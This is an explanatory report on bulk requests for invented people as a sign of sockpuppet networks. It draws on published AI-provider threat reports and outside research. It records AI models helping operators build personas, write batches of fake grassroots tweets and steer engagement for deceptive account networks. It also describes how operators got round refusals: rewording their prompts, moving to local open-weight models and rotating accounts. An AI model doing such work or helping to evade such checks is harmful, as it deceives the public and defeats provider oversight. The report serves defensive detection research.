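# Bulk requests for fictional people as a sign of sockpuppet networks

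## Why fake account networks need invented people, and what an AI company can see

A sockpuppet is an online account that someone presents as an independent person while also controlling other accounts. People use sockpuppets to stack votes, praise their own products, swindle strangers or push a political line. Anyone who runs more than a handful needs many invented people, with names, ages, home towns, faces and opinions, and a language model can write all of that in seconds. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) lists "making up names and bios for social media accounts" among the tasks political operators had used the company's models for. Novelists, game studios, software testers and pollsters ask for much the same material, so it is hard to tell from a request for a batch of invented people whether they are meant for sockpuppets.

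A persona is an invented person described fully enough for someone to write or speak as them. A persona profile is the set of fields in that description (name, age, place, job, views, bio, picture). A bulk persona request is a request, or a run of requests from one user, for many profiles.

In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) define a sockpuppet more broadly, as any account whose user controls at least one other and has at some point used both during the same period. They call that user the puppetmaster. This condition separates sockpuppetry from ban evasion, in which a user opens a new account only after losing the old one. Their definition doesn't require deceit, and they point out that some sockpuppets are harmless, as when a person has one account for work and another for a hobby. This section concerns deceptive networks, whose controllers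 pass the accounts off as separate people.

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. AI providers differ slightly on whether concealment is required. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) counts an operation as covert only if the actors conceal their identity or intentions. Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) treats concealment as typical rather than necessary. The difference hardly matters for sockpuppets, which hide their controllers by definition. Many sockpuppet networks, though, have no political purpose and are used to sell things or steal.

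### Why one operator needs many people

The simplest reason to invent people is to make one person or group look like many. Wikipedia's editors settle disputes by consensus, so one person with several accounts can fake a majority. Raszewski and De Kock list vote stacking and false majorities among the usual motives for sockpuppetry. On social media, readers judge how common an opinion is by how often they see it. Anthropic gives the example of a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and all push one political view over a week.

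A sockpuppet network works only if its accounts look unconnected. If a hundred accounts give the same age and job and use the same turns of phrase, they look like the work of one person. Researchers have also built software to link accounts by writing style and by the timing of their edits. A puppetmaster may want invented opponents as well as supporters. Raszewski and De Kock describe "straw man socks", accounts that argue the opposing side badly in order to discredit it.

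Operators also want to seem local, because a complaint about a new data center carries more weight from someone who lives nearby than from someone overseas. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes users, probably in China, who prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese for posts in which they posed as Americans from a variety of backgrounds. Such users lack a resident's everyday knowledge, but a language model can imitate it fairly well.

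Networks also need new identities because social media companies ban fake accounts, and a network that cannot replace its losses shrinks. An account that starts arguing about politics on its first day attracts suspicion, so operators prepare accounts in reserve. One commercial platform that Anthropic shut out ran more than 1,000 accounts on X and put each through a warm-up period before using it. By Raszewski and De Kock's definitions, some of this replacement is ban evasion rather than sockpuppetry, but it creates the same demand for new identities.

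Before language models, operators met that demand by buying old accounts from dealers, hijacking other people's accounts, copying photographs of real people, and filling in biographies from templates. But a bought account might carry years of posts in the wrong language, the owner of a hijacked one might complain, an image search could trace a stolen photograph, and a template left the same phrases across dozens of profiles. Some of these methods persist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who posed as lawyers, with profile pictures apparently either lifted from social media or generated with AI. The scammers sometimes used the same "attorney" at several fake law firms, which helps investigators connect one site to another.

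Language models have made it easy to write a different biography and voice for every fake account, but they haven't made it easy to attract an audience. Most of the material in Anthropic's influence cases drew little or no genuine engagement. OpenAI found that some posts from a single AI-written batch received tens of thousands of views while others received almost none, and it attributed the difference largely to how popular the posting accounts already were.

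### What the provider sees, and when

The provider, meaning the company that runs the language model, can see users' prompts, the model's answers and some account data. The account data can reveal more than any single prompt. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a group of users who drafted emails in the name of a Hong Kong consultancy. They prompted in Simplified Chinese characters, although Hong Kong typically uses Traditional ones, worked mostly during mainland Chinese business hours, and connected through VPNs, services that mask a user's location. Iranian operators in Anthropic's report registered with VPNs and foreign phone numbers but repeatedly named their institutions and job titles in conversation. One user in a Cambodian scam network gave "scammer" as their occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice.

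A provider does not normally see where the text goes. "Our visibility into these operations ends once it's live," Anthropic writes, and OpenAI admitted something similar in 2024. To learn whether a comment appeared in public, investigators have to search for it or ask someone else. OpenAI (2024) matched comments written with ChatGPT to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed that the Instagram account was linked to an Iranian network it had disrupted two years earlier.

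Operators also move between tools, so an AI company may see only part of their work. A user who asks a text model for portrait prompts may well take them to another company's image generator. Anthropic thinks one maker of fake news in Bangladesh did this with image prompts. Refusing a request does not necessarily stop the work. ChatGPT refused to help one user plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested to OpenAI that the campaign had gone ahead anyway.

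The provider has one advantage despite these limits, which is timing. An operator who wants each account to have its own identity needs the profiles before the accounts start posting, so a provider can receive the request before a social media company has anything to examine. Anthropic makes the same point about influence operations in general, saying that a social media site usually encounters an operation once its content is circulating, while a provider may encounter it "while the operation is still being built".

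Anthropic describes its ban on one network of fake news sites as early. It was early in the sense that hardly anyone had read the network's articles, though at least 8,913 had already been published. A request for personas could in principle come sooner than that, but there would be less context to help interpret it. An AI company may see only a list of invented people, before any fake account or post exists and before any reader has been deceived.

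### Forty residents of one county

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to invent forty residents of one county, each with a name, an age, a job, a town, a bio of no more than 150 characters and an image-generator prompt for a portrait. The user gives no reason. At least five kinds of people could plausibly send that request.

| Who asks | What the forty residents are for | Who should take them for real people |
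|---|---|---|
| Novelist | Neighbours and minor characters for a book set in the county | Nobody; readers know they are reading a novel |
| Game studio | Townspeople for players to meet | Nobody; players know the town is part of a game |
| Software tester | Profiles to fill an unreleased app | Nobody outside the test |
| Pollster | Descriptions for a model to answer survey questions as | Nobody, provided the pollster discloses the method |
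| Sockpuppet operator | Identities for forty accounts | Everyone who reads the accounts |

The last column distinguishes the operator from the others, and the request contains no direct evidence about it. The details that look incriminating have ordinary explanations. A 150-character limit suggests a profile box on a social media site, but the tester's app also has one, and a character's phone in the game might too. Forty people from a single county could be a fake grassroots movement or a small survey panel. Almost everyone on the list could use the portraits.

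More text would sometimes settle the matter. If the user adds that the forty will post in local Facebook groups and that nobody must connect them, the request contains a sign of deployment, meaning evidence that the user intends to present the invented people to others as real. A request without such a sign may still come from an operator, who can leave it out or say that the list is for a novel. There is some evidence that operators clean up their language when a model objects. In Anthropic's Malaysian case, after Claude refused parts of the work, the user negotiated blander wording and kept working towards the same capability. When Claude flagged that a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic was scoring staff articles partly on their politics, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scores.

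OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses the term "gray zone" for prompts that can be innocuous or abusive depending on the context. The request for forty residents is clearly one of these. A reviewer who saw only the request would have to guess whether the user was an influence operator. Guessing that they were would usually be wrong, because operators are probably a very small share of all users.

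### What the usage policies forbid

The policies of the three large American providers all forbid using invented people to deceive, but none forbids inventing people. The policies vary widely in how much detail they give about the ban on deception.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is the most explicit. The version in force since 12 November 2026 has a section on deceptive campaigns, which bars users from creating or operating fake personas and accounts "in order to mislead people about their origin or attribution". The section also bars misleading people about how widely a view is held or whether they are dealing with a human, and lists sockpuppets, fake reviews and astroturfing (passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous public feeling) as examples. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company already prohibited all this but had scattered the rules across its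 sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. An older version did prohibit fake personas that mislead others about where content comes from. The current disinformation section has its own rule on fake personas, but does not prohibit "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction".

OpenAI's rules are broader and shorter. Its *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation" and foreign or domestic election interference, but do not mention personas or fake accounts. A separate help page, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, lists fake testimonials, fake voter letters and fake comments among the things that nobody may create. OpenAI used to prohibit at least one type of product regardless of purpose. According to the policy's changelog, the company clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit tools for generating tweets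 and Instagram posts, and in October 2022 it moved to what it called an outcomes-based approach.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bars "frauds, scams, or other deceptive actions". Its impersonation rule covers any individual "living or dead", which, read literally, excludes people who never lived. A sockpuppet operator would more clearly violate the general ban on deception, or the rule against claiming that generated content was made solely by a human "in order to deceive". Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.

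The request for forty residents does not by itself break any of these policies. If it came from a sockpuppet operator, it would break Anthropic's policy even before any account posted, because the policy also bans creating the personas and building or contributing to systems for making sockpuppet accounts. Whether the request is a violation depends on what the user intends to do with the list, and the provider has to look beyond the request to judge that.

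## What documented operations asked language models for

Most influence operators that AI companies have exposed used language models to write content to post, such as comments and articles. Few published cases include bulk requests for fictional people. Of 27 operations that OpenAI and Anthropic have described since 2024, two clearly include such a request and three more include something close to one. These 27 are only part of the public record, since OpenAI alone has exposed 30 covert influence operations in two and a half years, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

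### Requests for invented people

The closest match to the request for forty residents is an early case, described in OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024). STOIC, an Israeli political campaign firm, ran a network on Facebook, Instagram, X and other sites. The operators asked OpenAI's models for fictional people and social media bios based on variables such as age, gender and location. Anyone using this method can keep changing the values to get more people. OpenAI doesn't say how many people STOIC requested, or whether they came in one batch or many.

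STOIC seems to have taken less care with faces. Many of its accounts used portraits that appeared to come from generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image-generating AI. Anyone can download new faces of this kind for almost nothing, yet several accounts shared the same one, and sometimes two accounts with the same face replied to the same post. The firm also switched accounts between campaigns within days, so a home town in the bio would do little to make them convincing. Between 1 and 4 May 2024, one X account posted what looked to OpenAI like an attempt at persona building, then something about Canada, then something about India.

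The same operators also asked about real Israelis who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, a trade union organisation. The models refused to supply personal information. A novelist might well ask for bios by age and location, but would have little reason to then ask about a union's real critics.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes the other clear case. A commercial operator ran more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X for clients in several countries. Claude helped create a persona with its own political alignment for each account and keep it consistent across platforms. It also wrote replies in the appropriate languages, drafted prompts for image generators and evaluated the resulting images. Most unusually, the operator used Claude to decide whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a given post.

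Anthropic's fuller paper on that operation adds that the operator kept the personas as structured data, meaning labelled fields that a program can read. This format suits how the operator used Claude, because a program that asks what each of a hundred people would do about a post has to send the right person's description with every question. The provider therefore received the personas repeatedly, with real posts attached, which is a very clear sign that they were in use. If someone had just pasted a list of bios into a spreadsheet, the provider might have seen them only once.

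Two operations from 2025 requested parts of profiles on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Operation “VAGue Focus”* (2025) describes users who wrote in Chinese and produced messages from supposed employees of three geopolitical organisations. OpenAI thought the messages resembled social engineering, or tricking people into giving up information or access. The users also obtained biographies for supposed journalists and analysts, and OpenAI found nine accounts on X. The claimed jobs mattered more here than the number of accounts, because a journalist or analyst has a plausible reason to send strangers questions.

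OpenAI's *Operation “Uncle Spam”* (2025) describes a Chinese-origin network that posted on both sides of divisive American issues on X, Bluesky and elsewhere. Its operators asked for posts and profile images, including logos for accounts posing as US military veterans. A veteran's standing to criticise a government depends on who they are, so even a short post needs some identity behind it.

Anthropic reports that users at three Iranian state propaganda institutions had Claude produce "persona systems" along with doctrine manuals, campaign plans and databases of targets. One of the three ran a content operation from a seminary in Mashhad, where dozens of activists repackaged the security services' public reporting under personas with no visible link to those services. Anthropic doesn't say how many personas the systems held or which fields described them.

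### Two surveillance cases

Two more requests for invented people appear in Anthropic's surveillance cases rather than its influence cases. In one, a user Anthropic linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a commercial intelligence vendor, was building a platform to classify social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The user had Claude write posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for what were probably fake people. Some posts supported the Iranian government and others opposed it. Anthropic also found more than 255 synthetic accounts, which it took as a sign that the vendor was building up a supply of fake accounts for later use.

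Anthropic's list of the account names makes that less certain. In the caption, Anthropic says that the user had seeded the names into a "synthetic training corpus", and that it did not assess them as having been in operational use. The vendor was building software to sort people by demographic group and politics, and developers often use invented examples to train or test such software. The 255 accounts could have been intended as sockpuppets, test data, or both. Their purpose isn't entirely clear, even though Anthropic could see far more of this user's work than a single prompt.

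The other surveillance case involved a user, aligned with the Chinese government, who was trying to recruit informants with access to Uyghur armed units in Syria. Claude declined several requests, including requests to generate fake personas on a large scale. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude objected to the number of personas or to the covert recruiting, so the case is weak evidence of how Claude would treat the same request without the recruiting.

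### Large networks with no recorded request for profiles

Anthropic's 2026 report describes three networks with roughly 250, 300 and 1,000 fake accounts, but it does not mention a request for persona profiles in any of them.

The network of 250 belonged to LKM Company, a French advertising agency that ran about 70 fake news sites. LKM used Claude mainly to write articles and rewrite real ones with a political slant. It signed the articles with the names of invented journalists. Its commenting accounts, many with AI-generated portraits, spread links to them. Anthropic describes these accounts in some detail but doesn't say who or what wrote their names and bios.

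The network of 1,000 accounts was part of the Malaysian election platform. Its builder used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make dashboards for running the accounts. One setting controlled how many artificial views a target should receive, and someone asked for a million for the prime minister's account. An account used only to add views doesn't need an invented biography as long as it looks active enough to avoid being shut down, which is more a software problem than a writing problem.

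The network of 300 "influencer" accounts was part of a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates. The only persona in Anthropic's description of that campaign is "Deadshot", a character the operator had Claude play. A standing file gave Deadshot the same mission across hundreds of sessions. Searching for the word "persona" to find influence operators would turn up Deadshot but might miss the 300 accounts.

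People connected to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an Iranian opposition group, made an AI-generated avatar for each article promoting its leader's political plan. They gave the avatars Persian voices and styled them as average Iranians, but didn't create accounts for them. The operation also impersonated a real activist. Its users had Claude read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts, copy his style and hold live conversations with his contacts.

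These operators may have bought ready-made accounts, used a template or generated the profiles with another model. OpenAI notes that threat actors don't always use only one model. It is also possible that some asked Claude for profiles and Anthropic left this out.

### Comments by the batch

Bulk requests are common in the published cases, usually for comments rather than fictional people. In Anthropic's Kenyan case, one user asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets on themes such as a cancelled electricity price rise, and told Claude to make them look like spontaneous grassroots opinion. The user supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags. Claude returned some batches as a small interactive page with a button to copy all 50 tweets. The user also used the same template for retail brands, with a link in every fifth post.

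A tweet about electricity bills reveals almost nothing about its author, which is probably why the Kenyan user didn't need personas. The instruction to sound spontaneous still shows the purpose. A request for fifty tweets that must not look coordinated is better evidence of an influence operation than a request for fifty characters with jobs and home towns, because the deception is explicit in the request.

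Other operators worked similarly. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes users in the "Tech and Tariffs" campaign who ordered set quantities of short comments in a colloquial tone. One user called the accounts that would post them a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform. The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that users in Sneer Review, a Chinese operation from 2025, mass-produced short political comments in several languages. High Five, the Philippine comment-spamming operation in OpenAI's June 2025 report, and Fish Food, a case from February 2026, also centered on batches of comments. OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025) mostly concerns social media posts, many about Vietnam's alleged environmental damage in the South China Sea.

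The Bangladeshi fake-news operation used a program to request content from Claude in batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. The user rotated through 29 Claude accounts to keep the program running. The output went into livestreams for rural viewers, so the operation didn't need to invent commenters.

Some requests for comments involved personas but did not ask for persona profiles. According to a news story reposted by Vulners, a security database, the operators of a Russian campaign that OpenAI's first influence report calls Bad Grammar had the models write comments as fictitious Americans from different demographic groups and both sides of politics. The Chinese operators of the "Data Center Bandwagon" campaign posed as immigrants, workers, students, mothers, clerks and investors. They asked ChatGPT for messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese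 police officer, by then living in the United States, to speak about American policy failures.

In cases like these, the invented person may appear only in an instruction. An operator can ask for a complaint from a mother in Ohio without ever requesting her name, bio or portrait, and a provider that looked only for lists of people would miss the request. The Data Center Bandwagon operators had clearly thought about fuller identities, since a work report they edited with ChatGPT recommended trustworthy "daily life personas" on Facebook, lifestyle posts to establish each account, and backup accounts. But OpenAI describes no request for the profiles themselves.

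### A few detailed people, or borrowed ones

Some of the most successful operations needed few invented people. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed an Iranian campaign, Bogus Bylines, and a Russian one, Dark Clark. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalists to place nearly 100 articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. One was Ervin B. Hoskins, supposedly a freelance writer. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) traces his work to Daily Kos, Middle East Monitor and a small Florida newspaper.

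The seven invented journalists had to withstand more scrutiny than a commenter does, since an editor might look them up. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), most of their bios listed the United States as home, and the operators opened accounts for them on Facebook, Instagram, X and other networks. One name, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Iran Journal says that the operators used ChatGPT to invent the journalists, but the only tasks it lists are revising articles and writing cover letters to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) gives a similar list, adding internal reports and batches of comments. Neither list mentions bios, so it is unclear whether anyone asked ChatGPT for them.

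Dark Clark used a single central persona and had little need to invent dozens more, because it had real employees. Russian operators apparently used the name Mia Clark to control the Social Research Center, a supposed research organisation in Latin America. They mostly asked ChatGPT for internal reports, and also for fake leaked documents and audio scripts. As far as OpenAI could tell, the centre's local employees did not know that they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was their own research, done in good faith.

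No Bell, from OpenAI's February 2026 report, also relied on a detailed persona, Manuel Godsin, rather than a crowd.

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category 1, for material stuck in one community, to Category 6. Zero Zeno, with its profiles by age, gender and location, reached Category 2. Dark Clark reached Category 5, the highest rating OpenAI has given an operation it disrupted, although the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Bogus Bylines offers a better comparison because the same operators published articles under seven names, which OpenAI put in Category 4, and posted comments in bulk, which it put in Category 2. Across its 30 cases, OpenAI likewise finds that operations that get into real media outlets tend to spread further than those that depend on fake accounts.

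If that pattern holds, watching for bulk persona requests will mostly catch the less effective operations. A request for one plausible journalist looks even more ordinary than a request for forty county residents and, based on the documented cases, may do more damage.

Other operators used the names of real experts instead of inventing people. The Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 promoted the International Burke Institute, whose website listed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 articles attributed to the institute's experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* says that experts, including some of the Council's own, never agreed to be listed.

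The Burke operators asked ChatGPT for logos for a dozen Telegram channels. The bio of one channel, American Observer, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". ChatGPT is unlikely to have written that, so the operators apparently used it for the channel's logo but not its bio.

The Russian state-media workers in Anthropic's report had even less need for invented people. They used Claude to edit material for outlets that already had audiences, such as Sputnik and RT. The Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had a real radio station. OpenAI's case study of Stop News (2025) describes what looked like a marketing company producing political material alongside advertisements for Russian businesses, including unlicensed gambling. Doppelganger, a Russian network in OpenAI's first influence report, produced comments as well as translated articles for bogus websites.

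### Counting the cases

The table covers the seven influence operations that used the model for work involving some part of a persona profile. "Voice only" means the operators requested comments written as if by a person with that trait, but no request for a profile was reported. A dash means the published account mentions no request for that part.

| Operation | Age, gender or background | Job or bio | Politics | Picture | Posts or messages |
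|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Zeno | Requested | Requested | – | – | Requested |
| Anthropic's 2025 commercial case | – | – | Requested | Image prompts requested | Requested |
| VAGue Focus | – | Requested | – | – | Requested |
| Uncle Spam | – | – | – | Requested | Requested |
| Iranian institutions | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Requested |
| Bad Grammar | Voice only | – | Voice only | – | Requested |
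| Data Center Bandwagon | Voice only | Voice only | – | – | Requested |

None of the seven operations in the table requested every part. Posts are the only part that all seven requested, and the part an operation can least do without.

Sorting all 27 operations by the persona work in their published descriptions gives the following count.

| What the published account shows | Operations | Number |
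|---|---|---|
| A bulk persona request | Zero Zeno; Anthropic's 2025 commercial case | 2 |
| Parts of several profiles, or persona systems of unstated size | VAGue Focus; Uncle Spam; Iranian institutions | 3 |
| Many fake accounts or faces, with no reported request for profiles | LKM; Malaysian platform; UAE campaign; People's Mojahedin | 4 |
| One or a few named personas | No Bell; Dark Clark; Bogus Bylines | 3 |
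| Comments in varied invented voices | Bad Grammar; Data Center Bandwagon | 2 |
| Mainly posts, articles, plans or reports | Doppelganger; Sneer Review; High Five; Stop News; Nine-emdash Line; Fish Food; China's "Cyber Special Operations"; Tech and Tariffs; International Burke Institute; Central African radio; Russian state media; Bangladeshi fake news; Kenyan tweets | 13 |

Two in 27 is about 7%, or about 19% with the three partial cases included. Placing Zero Zeno in the top row is a judgement, because OpenAI describes personas built from variables without saying how many. The count leaves out the two surveillance cases, which would add a refused bulk request and an ambiguous stock of 255 accounts. It also leaves out five other operations OpenAI has named: Spamouflage and the International Union of Virtual Media, both in *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024); Helgoland Bite and Storm-2035,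 from June 2025; and Trolling Stone, from February 2026.

### Why two in 27 is not a detection rate

The reports don't show what share of all influence operators a provider could catch by watching for bulk persona requests, because they leave out the operators no provider has caught.

The way a provider looks for operators also affects what it finds. Suppose that one operator in ten requests personas in bulk, and that a provider finds operators only by searching for such requests. Every case it publishes will include one, so the signal will appear to identify every operator even though it misses nine in ten. A provider that works from tips about accounts already posting would find operators whether or not they had asked for personas, but it might overlook requests made months earlier and so could undercount them. The published cases came from both internal detection and outside tips, so it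 is hard to say whether they overstate or understate how often operators make bulk requests.

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel threats it had identified. It picked its 2025 examples because they clearly illustrated emerging trends, although it also called them representative of broader patterns. A user who asks for thirty bios and leaves probably wouldn't get a case study, because the request isn't novel, unlike an operation in which Claude decides what a hundred accounts should like.

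The case studies also leave out details. They compress what may be hundreds of sessions into a few paragraphs, and their authors have no particular reason to list every profile field. Anthropic's summary of trends says that operators invented biographies for fake reporters, but its individual case studies mention the reporters' names and hardly any biographies, so they evidently omit at least some persona work. The count therefore probably understates what these 27 operations requested, though I would not want to guess by how much.

 

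The 27 cases don't come from 27 separate operators either. OpenAI linked Anthropic's 2025 commercial case to the same actor as A2Z, an operation it had disrupted the year before. Anthropic tied its Central African case to Politology, an organisation descended from the Wagner Group's influence work, and Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw signs of a connection between Politology and Dark Clark. If an organisation behind two cases prefers using employees to sockpuppets, that preference can lower the count twice.

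The count excludes operators who run a model on their own computers, because no provider receives their requests. OpenAI says the strategy behind China's "cyber special operations" emphasised Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run locally. An operator who expects a commercial model to refuse a large persona request has a good reason to make that request locally and use ChatGPT for routine tasks such as editing status reports.

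Some operators request personas in bulk, but many published cases give no sign of such a request. The count can't show how suspicious a bulk request is, because that also depends on how often innocent users make one, and threat reports don't cover innocent users.

### Networks that outside researchers found

Researchers outside the AI companies usually start from accounts that are already posting, so they can find networks that no provider has reported. But they can see only the profiles, not the prompts.

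In 2024, the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University described a sockpuppet network of 686 accounts on X that used language models to write political posts. The operators started with OpenAI's models and later switched to an open-weight one. After the switch, a provider would have had no requests for posts or fictional people to examine.

In *Pundit by Prompt*, Sadek and Turner (2026) of Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, identified more than 300 channels and accounts on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites. Over 150 featured a recurring set of AI-generated commentators on world affairs, and more than 140 YouTube channels carried deepfakes of real public figures. One invented commentator appeared on 154 channels. The people who made these videos needed only a few invented commentators for many channels, whereas a sockpuppet network that gives every account its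 own identity needs a new person for each one.

Even with the finished videos, Sadek and Turner could not tell whether this was an influence operation. They couldn't identify the operators or confirm that the operators were working together. Anti-Western and pro-Chinese commentary recurred, but much of the material was factual, and some of the channels may have been run only for advertising money. Most of the YouTube videos were also labeled as altered or synthetic.

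Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* found that some AI-enabled influence operations rely mainly on mass-produced, low-quality content that gets minimal engagement. The batches of comments in the providers' reports fit that description better than carefully written backstories do. The providers' cases are also small compared with some of the networks that social media companies remove. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) mentions X's takedown of a network of 200,000 accounts, about 200 times the size of the Malaysian one.

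## The parts of a persona request and what each one reveals

Nearly everyone who invents a person gives them a name, an age and a home, so a request for those fields reveals little by itself. The details requested can reveal more, because a fake social media profile has to fit the site's format and convince a suspicious stranger. A user preparing one may ask for things that a novelist or a software tester doesn't need.

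### Meliorator's stored identities

The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024) gives an unusually detailed record of what one operation kept about its invented people. It describes Meliorator, software that affiliates of the Russian state broadcaster RT used to run fake accounts on X. The bureau wrote the advisory with American, Dutch and Canadian partners to warn social media companies. RT had access to the software as early as 2022. American authorities seized nearly 1,000 accounts, according to Dark Reading's *Feds Uncover Sprawling, GenAI-Enabled Russian Troll Farm*, and the Justice Department said that the profiles often purported to belong to people in the United States.

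Meliorator's developers called each false identity a "soul". An operator created one by choosing an archetype or setting particular fields, and the software filled in the rest. Archetypes grouped accounts with similar politics. An algorithm used the archetype to generate a location, an ideology and biographical details, so in effect it invented a person to fit the politics. The software then registered the person on X and stored the identity in a searchable database. A separate tab, "thoughts", held the actions that one soul or a group of souls could carry out, such as liking, sharing or commenting on a post.

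The software made three types of bot, meaning an account that a program operates, and they needed very different amounts of invention.

| Type of bot | What the profile contained | What the bot did |
|---|---|---|
| Full profile | Name, location, profile photo, cover photo and a short bio showing its politics | Spread the operation's material and was the most active |
| Sparse profile | Usually a username and very little else | Liked posts that others had shared |
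| Profile built from collected data | Details from a web crawler or other data repositories | Gained followers through heavy activity, then amplified disinformation |

The FBI considered the bots built from collected data the most convincing. Only the full profiles required anything like a bulk persona request, and Meliorator didn't need a language model for those either. It used Faker, a free tool that programmers normally use to fill test databases with made-up names and addresses. The FBI calls the whole package AI-enhanced, but it specifically describes only the profile photos as AI-made. An operation that fills in its profiles this way doesn't have to ask an AI company for invented people.

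A provider might still see somebody building such a system through their requests to a coding model. A database of people with columns for home town and political ideology could be for a survey, but few innocent projects also need to record the internet address each person should appear to connect from and whether they have an account on X yet. Meliorator gave each persona an internet address that matched its supposed location.

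### Names, ages and places

A fake account's name has to suit its face, and operators often get the two from different places. Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024) describe 1,420 Twitter accounts with AI-generated portraits in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*. Almost all had believable names, but occasionally the name did not fit the apparent gender or race of the face. Requesting a name and a portrait description together avoids this mismatch. Novelists and game designers also want names and faces to match, so a request for both is weak evidence of a sockpuppet network.

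A request for usernames points more directly to a website, since few characters in a novel need one. But operators can get usernames without asking for them. *The evolving role of AI-generated media in shaping disinformation campaigns* (2025), from the Atlantic Council think tank's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), lists the usernames of accounts that DFRLab thought were connected to STOIC, the Israeli firm behind Zero Zeno. Many consist of a first name, part of a surname and a string of digits. They look like the usernames X suggests to new users, so the operators probably didn't invent them.

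Operators and other users both commonly ask for demographic variety. In Georgia, the fact-checking group Myth Detector identified 230 fake accounts that supported statements by the prime minister. According to JAMnews' *Myth Detector*, their creators had designed them to look like members of different social and demographic groups. A crowd is more persuasive if it looks like a cross-section of the country. A pollster also wants a cross-section, and may specify exact age and sex quotas from a census.

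A persona's location can show which population the user wants to imitate, and the provider can compare it with the user's apparent location. RT's affiliates posed as people of several nationalities and aimed material at countries including Poland, Germany, Spain and Israel. A mismatch between the two locations is a poor signal on its own, because a Polish studio making a game about Texas would produce the same mismatch. The timing of a request may add a little evidence. Forty fictional residents of a county about to hold a referendum would interest a campaigner more than forty from a random county, although pollsters are drawn to the same places at the same time.

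### Bios

The bios in Meliorator's full profiles were short and showed the persona's political leanings. The FBI also lists bios, along with replies and reposts, among the places where the bots repeated one another's disinformation, so a bio could spread a message as well as describe the persona.

A length limit like the one in the request for forty residents is weak evidence that the personas are meant for real accounts. A number that matches one site's current limit is slightly stronger evidence for that site than the word "short", although sites can change their limits.

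Models can miss a requested length, which can lead to a second request. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, asked four small models for political replies of about 300 characters. When the models answered a post directly, between 3% and 25% of their replies came within 20% of that length, depending on the model. Larger and newer models probably do better. Still, a user who returns to get thirty bios trimmed to an exact number of characters is likely to be pasting them into something with a length limit, and is less likely to be a novelist.

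A bio's contents can be more informative than its length. A novelist's notes on a character tend to include what the character hides or doesn't know about herself, while a social media bio contains only what a person would tell strangers, often in the first person and sometimes with hashtags. If a user asks for a version of each bio for each of three named sites, each invented person will apparently have three accounts. App designers and marketing students might also ask for that, but a novelist would have little reason to.

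### Backstories and assigned opinions

An operator needs a backstory only for an account whose posts will describe its fictional owner for long enough to risk contradictions. Meliorator's sparse bots never faced that risk. If the persona is a nurse who argues about hospitals every week, whoever writes her posts has to remember where she works and how many children she has.

Operators with a message to spread decide first what their personas must believe. Their request to a language model might list people who share one conclusion and ask for a different reason for each. For example, a nurse opposes the new data center because of the noise, and a farmer opposes it because of the water. Assigned opinions don't suit some innocent uses, since a pollster would learn nothing from answers fixed in advance, and a novelist is unlikely to need forty neighbours who oppose one building for forty separate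 reasons. But a teacher preparing a mock debate needs assigned opinions, and so does a developer testing software that sorts people by their politics. A list with opinions on both sides doesn't rule out a sockpuppet network, because some operators argue both sides.

Olejnik's experiment shows that a model needs little biography to argue. He gave each of eight personas an ideology, a communication style, a tone and an instruction, such as to agree, disagree or be sceptical. He also gave them an age and gender, which he did not analyse, but no names, home towns or life stories. The instruction to agree or disagree comes closest to a sign of deployment because it sets in advance how the persona will react to other people's posts, whereas a character in a novel reacts only to what the novelist writes.

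Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, also told the models not to mention being AI. He used old Reddit threads and posted none of the replies, but anyone reviewing his instructions might reasonably have suspected him of being an influence operator.

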